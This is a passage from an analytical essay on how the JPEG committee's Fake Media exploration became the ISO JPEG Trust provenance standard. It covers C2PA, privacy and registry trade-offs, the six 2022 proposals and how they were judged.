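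The JPEG committee required support for both identifying people and protecting their identity, and left the choice to each use. A provenance record can identify a camera without naming a person, use a pseudonym, or encrypt a name so that only certain people can read it. But the makers of cameras and software choose the default settings, and most people never change them.

C2PA has faced the same conflict. In an early specification, it based trust decisions on the identity of the actor behind the signing key. According to Kaye and Dixon, C2PA removed identified humans from the core specification in version 2.0, in January 2024, partly to avoid exposing at-risk creators. After that, only hardware and software counted as actors. A month later, a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, formed partly to develop an optional way to add verified identities. ISO's 2025 draft recommends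 an identity statement for attribution and gives that group's version as an example.

I think it was right to make names optional, but leaving out a photographer's name doesn't make the photographer anonymous. An election expert who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned that metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes governments issuing certificates to their citizens and using them to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

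Redaction, the removal of a statement from an existing record, gives partial protection. C2PA's rules let someone delete the location and keep the camera details, but they don't allow deletion of the list of edits, and the record must show that a redaction took place. This prevents secret tampering, but it also lets a hostile reader see that there was something to hide. ISO's draft also allows encryption of individual statements, except for the list of edits and the hashes that tie the record to the picture.

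### One register or many

The committee also required support for both centralised and decentralised registration. A single registrar can correct mistakes and delete entries when the law requires it. It can also refuse users, go out of business or give in to government pressure. A blockchain removes the dependence on one registrar, but its entries are permanent, which makes it a poor place to store personal data.

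*AMP* (2020), a design for authenticating media through provenance, offers a compromise. A consortium with open governance rules oversees the system and records its governance operations in a ledger so that others can audit them. The members would still have to agree on whom to admit.

The committee kept the call open to more technologies by requiring both kinds, but it postponed the question of how someone who finds a picture without a record would know which register to search. Two systems could also each meet the requirement without being able to read each other's entries.

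Decentralised storage doesn't settle who decides whom to trust, either. C2PA has no central store of records, but it keeps a list of trusted certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for signers. As late as July 2025, Kaye and Dixon found little public information about who managed the list or how applicants were tested.

### Should pictures without a record count as untrustworthy?

Temmermans and colleagues justify their long-term rule against assets without provenance by pointing to the stripping of metadata. The security argument is sound, because if a missing record carried no penalty, anyone could make a labelled AI image look like an ordinary photograph by deleting the label. The rule would also give platforms a reason to stop stripping metadata, since their users' pictures would otherwise lose credibility. Temmermans repeated the aim in *Digital Media Authenticity* (2024),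 after the exploration had ended, and ISO's 2025 draft describes assets from services that strip the metadata as "not trustworthy".

A rule that rejects pictures without a valid record will reject many genuine ones unless adoption is very wide. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are deceptive and that none of these has a valid record. If 90 per cent of the 9,900 genuine pictures have one, 990 do not, so the rule rejects about ten genuine pictures for every deceptive one. At 99 per cent adoption, the ratio is about one to one. The rule works better where deception is common. If half of all pictures are deceptive and 90 per cent of the genuine ones have records, it rejects ten deceptive pictures for every genuine one. These figures overstate the rule's accuracy because they assume that forgers never obtain a valid signature. Kaye and Dixon report tests in which researchers signed forged images,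 including driving licences, although one of C2PA's main drafters blamed most such failures on particular products rather than on the specification.

Genuine pictures from some groups would be more likely than others to remain unsigned. Many would come from people with old phones or without access to approved tools. One camera maker planned to offer C2PA functions only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. An electoral researcher described warnings of "unknown" origin, which appeared because the signing certificates were not on an approved list, and expected the warnings to make viewers distrust the pictures. Other unsigned pictures would come from people who could sign but are afraid to, such as a witness to police violence whose phone might identify them.

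The rule is also hard to reconcile with the promise of choice. C2PA's *Content Credentials* strongly encourages developers to let creators control whether certain provenance data goes into the record. But if leaving out the whole record makes a picture untrustworthy, a frightened witness can't leave it out and still have the picture trusted.

"Unverified" would be a better default than "untrustworthy" for a picture with no record, because viewers would know to look for other evidence without taking the missing record as a sign of deceit. A stricter rule is reasonable where one party can supply the tools and everyone knows the terms, as when a car insurer requires customers to use its app. JPEG Trust allows both approaches because each organisation can set its own conditions in a "trust profile". An insurer could reject every unsigned dashboard photograph, while a human rights group could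 accept an unsigned video and look for witnesses.

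## Calling for proposals, judging them and starting JPEG Trust

In January 2022, at its 94th meeting, the JPEG Committee released a draft call for proposals with the latest use cases and requirements, and asked for comments. It issued the final call, document N100157, at its 95th meeting in April. Companies and universities offering technology had until 20 July to register their interest and until 19 October to submit proposals. Six had registered by the 96th meeting in late July, and others could still submit without having registered (JPEG, 2022). The committee heard six responses at its 97th meeting, which opened on 24 October.

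### Why meeting one requirement was enough

JPEG accepted any proposal that addressed at least one requirement, so specialists could take part. For example, a university group with a good way to compare two versions of a file did not also have to build a signing system and a register. If JPEG had demanded a complete system, it would probably have received proposals only from large companies and consortia that already had one.

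However, the committee could not easily rank proposals that did different jobs. It also could not be sure that the proposals would cover every requirement, and it would have to make the chosen parts fit together. For example, Newcastle University's proposal stored its metadata in XMP, a text-based format that works with many file types, while C2PA's used JPEG's own JUMBF boxes. A program written for only one of these would not find metadata stored in the other.

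### The six responses

JPEG (2022) published the proponents' names and the titles of their proposals after the October meeting. Newcastle's proposal was titled "Response to JPEG Fake Media standardization call". Temmermans and colleagues (2023) give its system's name as TRAIT.

| Proponent | Proposal | Part of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe/C2PA | C2PA Specification | A format for signed provenance records |
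| Huawei | Provenance and Right Management for Digital Contents in JPEG Fake Media | Provenance combined with rights |
| Sony Group Corporation | Methods to keep track provenance of media asset and signing data | Tracking an asset's history and signing data |
| Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB)/imec | Media revision history tracking via asset decomposition and serialization | Comparing successive versions of a file |
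| UPC | MIPAMS Provenance module | Provenance as one module of a larger system |
| Newcastle University | TRAIT | Registering pictures and detecting changes |

The JPEG Committee's documentation page does not include the proposals themselves. The titles of the proposals from Huawei, Sony and UPC (the Polytechnic University of Catalonia) indicate the subject but not the method.

Adobe and C2PA offered a specification that covered the path from camera to viewer. ISO later used the same design in JPEG Trust. A camera or editing program first writes assertions, which are statements that record details such as the device that took the picture, the edits made to it and the hash of its pixels. It lists them in a claim, signs the claim, and packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest. Each later program can add its own manifest, so the file accumulates a history. If someone changes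 the pixels without adding a manifest, the stored hash no longer matches, and a rewritten assertion no longer matches the signed claim.

This proposal went beyond the 2021 division of labour, which made the Content Authenticity Initiative responsible for the framework and JPEG responsible only for the signalling syntax. The call's requirements also covered registration and a trust model. Adobe and C2PA responded with a complete framework that already used JPEG's boxes, and JPEG could now standardise the framework as well as the syntax.

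The VUB/imec proposal dealt with a narrower problem. Temmermans, Caldwell and Vanhamel (2024) later published a method under the same title, *Media revision history tracking via asset decomposition and serialization*. The method starts from the version control systems that programmers use, which store successive versions of a text and show what changed between them. Such a system treats a photograph as a single opaque block of data. If a news agency corrects the caption, the system registers a new file but cannot show that only the caption changed.

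The method of Temmermans and colleagues splits the file into components and writes them out in a structured form, so that the system can track each one separately. This would also reveal changes to metadata boxes, which a viewer would miss because the picture looks the same. But comparing versions does not prove who made a change, so the method would still need signatures from elsewhere. A stricter call would have excluded proposals like this one.

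Newcastle proposed a service as well as a format. Rainey, Elawady and colleagues (2023), in *TRAIT*, describe how it works:

1. A photographer uploads a picture and enters a name and location. The service computes a hash of the picture, which becomes its permanent identifier.
2. The service writes a record into the picture's XMP metadata and onto a blockchain, and stores a copy of the picture on a distributed file server.
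3. Each modified version gets its own identifier and a pointer to its parent, so a user can retrieve the whole family of versions from a single identifier.
4. When someone submits a picture that carries TRAIT metadata, the service compares its hash with the stored one. If they differ, a detection program estimates the probability of a change and marks the suspicious areas.

Rainey and colleagues found that C2PA had no way to detect tampering and no repository for the metadata. They write that TRAIT meets most of the requirements in the call, and its record does have fields for the probability of a change, the detection method, the region, the type and the purpose.

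The evidence that TRAIT works is thin, however, because it consists of two worked examples, with no error rates. In the first, a user filters a photographer's picture and tries to register it as his own, and the service recognises it from the metadata still in the file. Going by the published description, a thief who deleted that metadata first could register the filtered picture as new, since its hash would not match any registered picture. In the second, a collector photographs a painting and the service finds differences from a registered photograph of the original. Two photographs of the same genuine painting would also differ in light and angle, and Rainey and colleagues do not test whether the detector can tell those differences from signs of forgery.

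### How the committee judged the proposals

JPEG put the details of the evaluation process in the call. According to the three basic principles that Temmermans and colleagues give in the 2023 paper, the process was to be open, transparent, fair and unbiased, allow detailed technical discussion, and move efficiently towards a starting solution for the standard. These are sensible rules for running a discussion, but they don't define what makes one proposal technically better than another.

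The committee wrote two reports on the call. The first, N100314, dates from the October 2022 meeting, where the proponents presented their work. The second, N100388, is an update from the January 2023 meeting, where JPEG (2023) announced that the evaluation was complete. The press releases and the 2023 paper give no scores and do not match elements of the standard to particular proposals.

Responses to other JPEG calls in 2022 were easier to measure. For JPEG AI, a format that compresses pictures with neural networks, the committee assessed picture quality and complexity and combined the solutions of two proponents. It also evaluated five methods for compressing point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, and selected one as the basis of a standard. Provenance has no single measure like compression efficiency. The committee could still have measured how large each provenance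 record was, whether it survived recompression and how often a forged one passed, but no such tests appear in its public accounts of the Fake Media evaluation.

JPEG decided to combine the proposals before it finished judging them. In its press release on the October meeting, JPEG said that the evaluation would take place "in the coming months" and that the standard would combine the best elements of all six. The evaluation could therefore decide which elements to use, but not select a single winner. Temmermans and colleagues later wrote that the standard drew on "several elements of the various proposals", which does not make clear whether all six contributed.

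Combining the proposals made sense because the call had invited partial solutions. It also fits the committee's usual procedure, in which members select an initial set of tools, then improve and complete them together. If the committee had picked a single winner, the project might have lost the other proponents' help. And since C2PA's records already used JUMBF, a rival JPEG format for the same purpose would have left camera and software makers with two formats to support. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily check the committee's choices without a published account of which parts it took from whom.

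### Organisers who were also proponents

At least three of the six proposals came from bodies whose staff had helped run or shape the exploration. Temmermans, who chaired the ad hoc group, worked at VUB and imec. Rosenthol, who spoke at the first workshop, worked for Adobe. Bhowmik, the co-chair, had moved to Newcastle by the time he and Rainey published their TRAIT paper.

These organisations therefore had inside knowledge of the requirements, although the drafts were public. In May 2022, shortly after the final call, Temmermans, Bhowmik and colleagues also published their own media security framework. The framework, which was not one of the six proposals, describes what its functions do but leaves their implementation open.

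Such overlaps, like the ties between the committee and its workshop guests, are normal in standards work. JPEG had some safeguards, since the call and the mailing list were open to anyone and the resulting standard still had to pass formal ballots. But JPEG did not say in its announcements whether proponents stepped aside when the group discussed their proposals, or whether independent assessors took part.

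There is no evidence that any of these people favoured an employer's proposal. The chair's institution did not obviously benefit, because in 2023 Temmermans and colleagues still described version control as a possible later addition. C2PA's design became central to the standard, but its technical advantages explain this well enough, above all that it already worked with JPEG's boxes.

### How Fake Media became JPEG Trust

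After its January 2023 meeting, JPEG announced that it had "initiated the process for establishing a new standard", but it still called the project JPEG Fake Media. The name JPEG Trust appeared in the announcement of the 99th meeting, held from 24 to 28 April 2023. According to that announcement, carried in ACM SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, JPEG had begun developing a new international standard whose first part would be called Core Foundation. Neither announcement gives the date when the work item was formally approved.

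In their 2023 paper, Temmermans and colleagues explain that the committee wanted a name that covered legitimate changes to pictures and new uses such as NFTs as well as fakes. The name was also meant to reflect the standard's expected benefits of trust, interoperability and more useful media. The change avoided calling a harmlessly brightened photograph "fake". But "JPEG Trust" is an ambitious name, since a signed record can show who vouches for a picture, but viewers must still decide whether to believe them.

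The NFT part of the plan attracted less interest. By its 101st meeting, in the autumn of 2023, JPEG had received two expressions of interest in its separate NFT call (JPEG, 2023). The committee also changed the name in the old Fake Media requirements document at that meeting and added use cases for composited images.

The timetable of January 2022 proved surprisingly accurate:

| Step | Planned | Actual |
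| --- | --- | --- |
| Final call | April 2022 | April 2022 |
| Evaluation | October 2022 | October 2022 to January 2023 |
| First working draft | January 2023 | Still in preparation in spring 2023 |
| Draft International Standard | January 2024 | January 2024 |
| International Standard | October 2024 | Approved by the October 2024 meeting, published in January 2025 |

The committee was late with the working draft but made up the time. It approved a Committee Draft for consultation at the 101st meeting. JPEG justified the "rapid schedule" by how fast fake media and misinformation were spreading, especially through generative AI. One meeting later, JPEG (2024) announced the Draft International Standard, the version that national standards bodies vote on. In his report on the October 2024 Berlin meeting, Pinheiro wrote that ISO had approved Core Foundation.

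### What reached the standard

ISO (2025) published the first edition of Core Foundation in January 2025. The August 2025 draft of the second edition describes how the framework is meant to work. A program derives a set of Trust Indicators from the picture's Trust Record (its collection of manifests), its other metadata and the picture itself. It then tests these indicators against the Trust Profile that the user or organisation has chosen, and writes the result in a Trust Report.

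ISO's examples include a camera profile that checks whether anyone has modified a picture since its creation and whether its GPS data place it in China. Another profile checks whether a picture came from generative AI, and a third fails any picture without manifests. The result of an assessment therefore depends largely on who writes the rules. The wording of the report also matters. In the camera example, the report concludes from the GPS data that the picture was taken in China, but the data would be wrong if the camera had received a false location.

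C2PA's influence is clearest in the Trust Record. ISO requires the box that holds it to carry the label "c2pa", takes many of its definitions from the C2PA specification, and treats JPEG Trust and C2PA boxes as interchangeable unless it states otherwise. Many of the terms that differ mean the same thing. In JPEG Trust, a C2PA manifest store is called a Trust Record and a C2PA manifest is called a Trust Manifest.

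JPEG Trust also has features of its own, including the Trust Declaration, a first manifest that contains only mandatory assertions, and instructions for putting records into further JPEG formats such as JPEG 2000. ISO does not attribute the indicators, profiles and reports to C2PA. Unlike C2PA's core specification, JPEG Trust still counts people as actors.

Other proposals are harder to trace in the standard. Huawei's proposal had intellectual property rights in its title, and the second edition adds declarations of these rights, but ISO bases them on an existing web standard and does not mention Huawei. None of the standard's four parts is devoted to version control, the subject of the VUB/imec proposal.

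By July 2026 all four parts were well advanced. In ACM SIGMM Records' *About Antonio Pinheiro*, which collects reports on the committee's meetings, the April report describes the second edition of Core Foundation as recently published, but the July report describes it as complete and not yet published. The later report is probably more reliable. Part 2, on profiles and reports, had reached the final draft stage. Part 3, on watermarking, and Part 4, on reference software, were Draft International Standards.

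The committee was also considering a new structure for the whole family, with a separate place for "emerging detection technologies". That would bring JPEG Trust closer to Newcastle's 2022 proposal, which combined provenance records with a detector. The committee planned to hold the first JPEG Trust Summit in London on 12 and 13 November 2026, and JPEG (2026) invited experts from industry, universities, government, cultural heritage and standards bodies.
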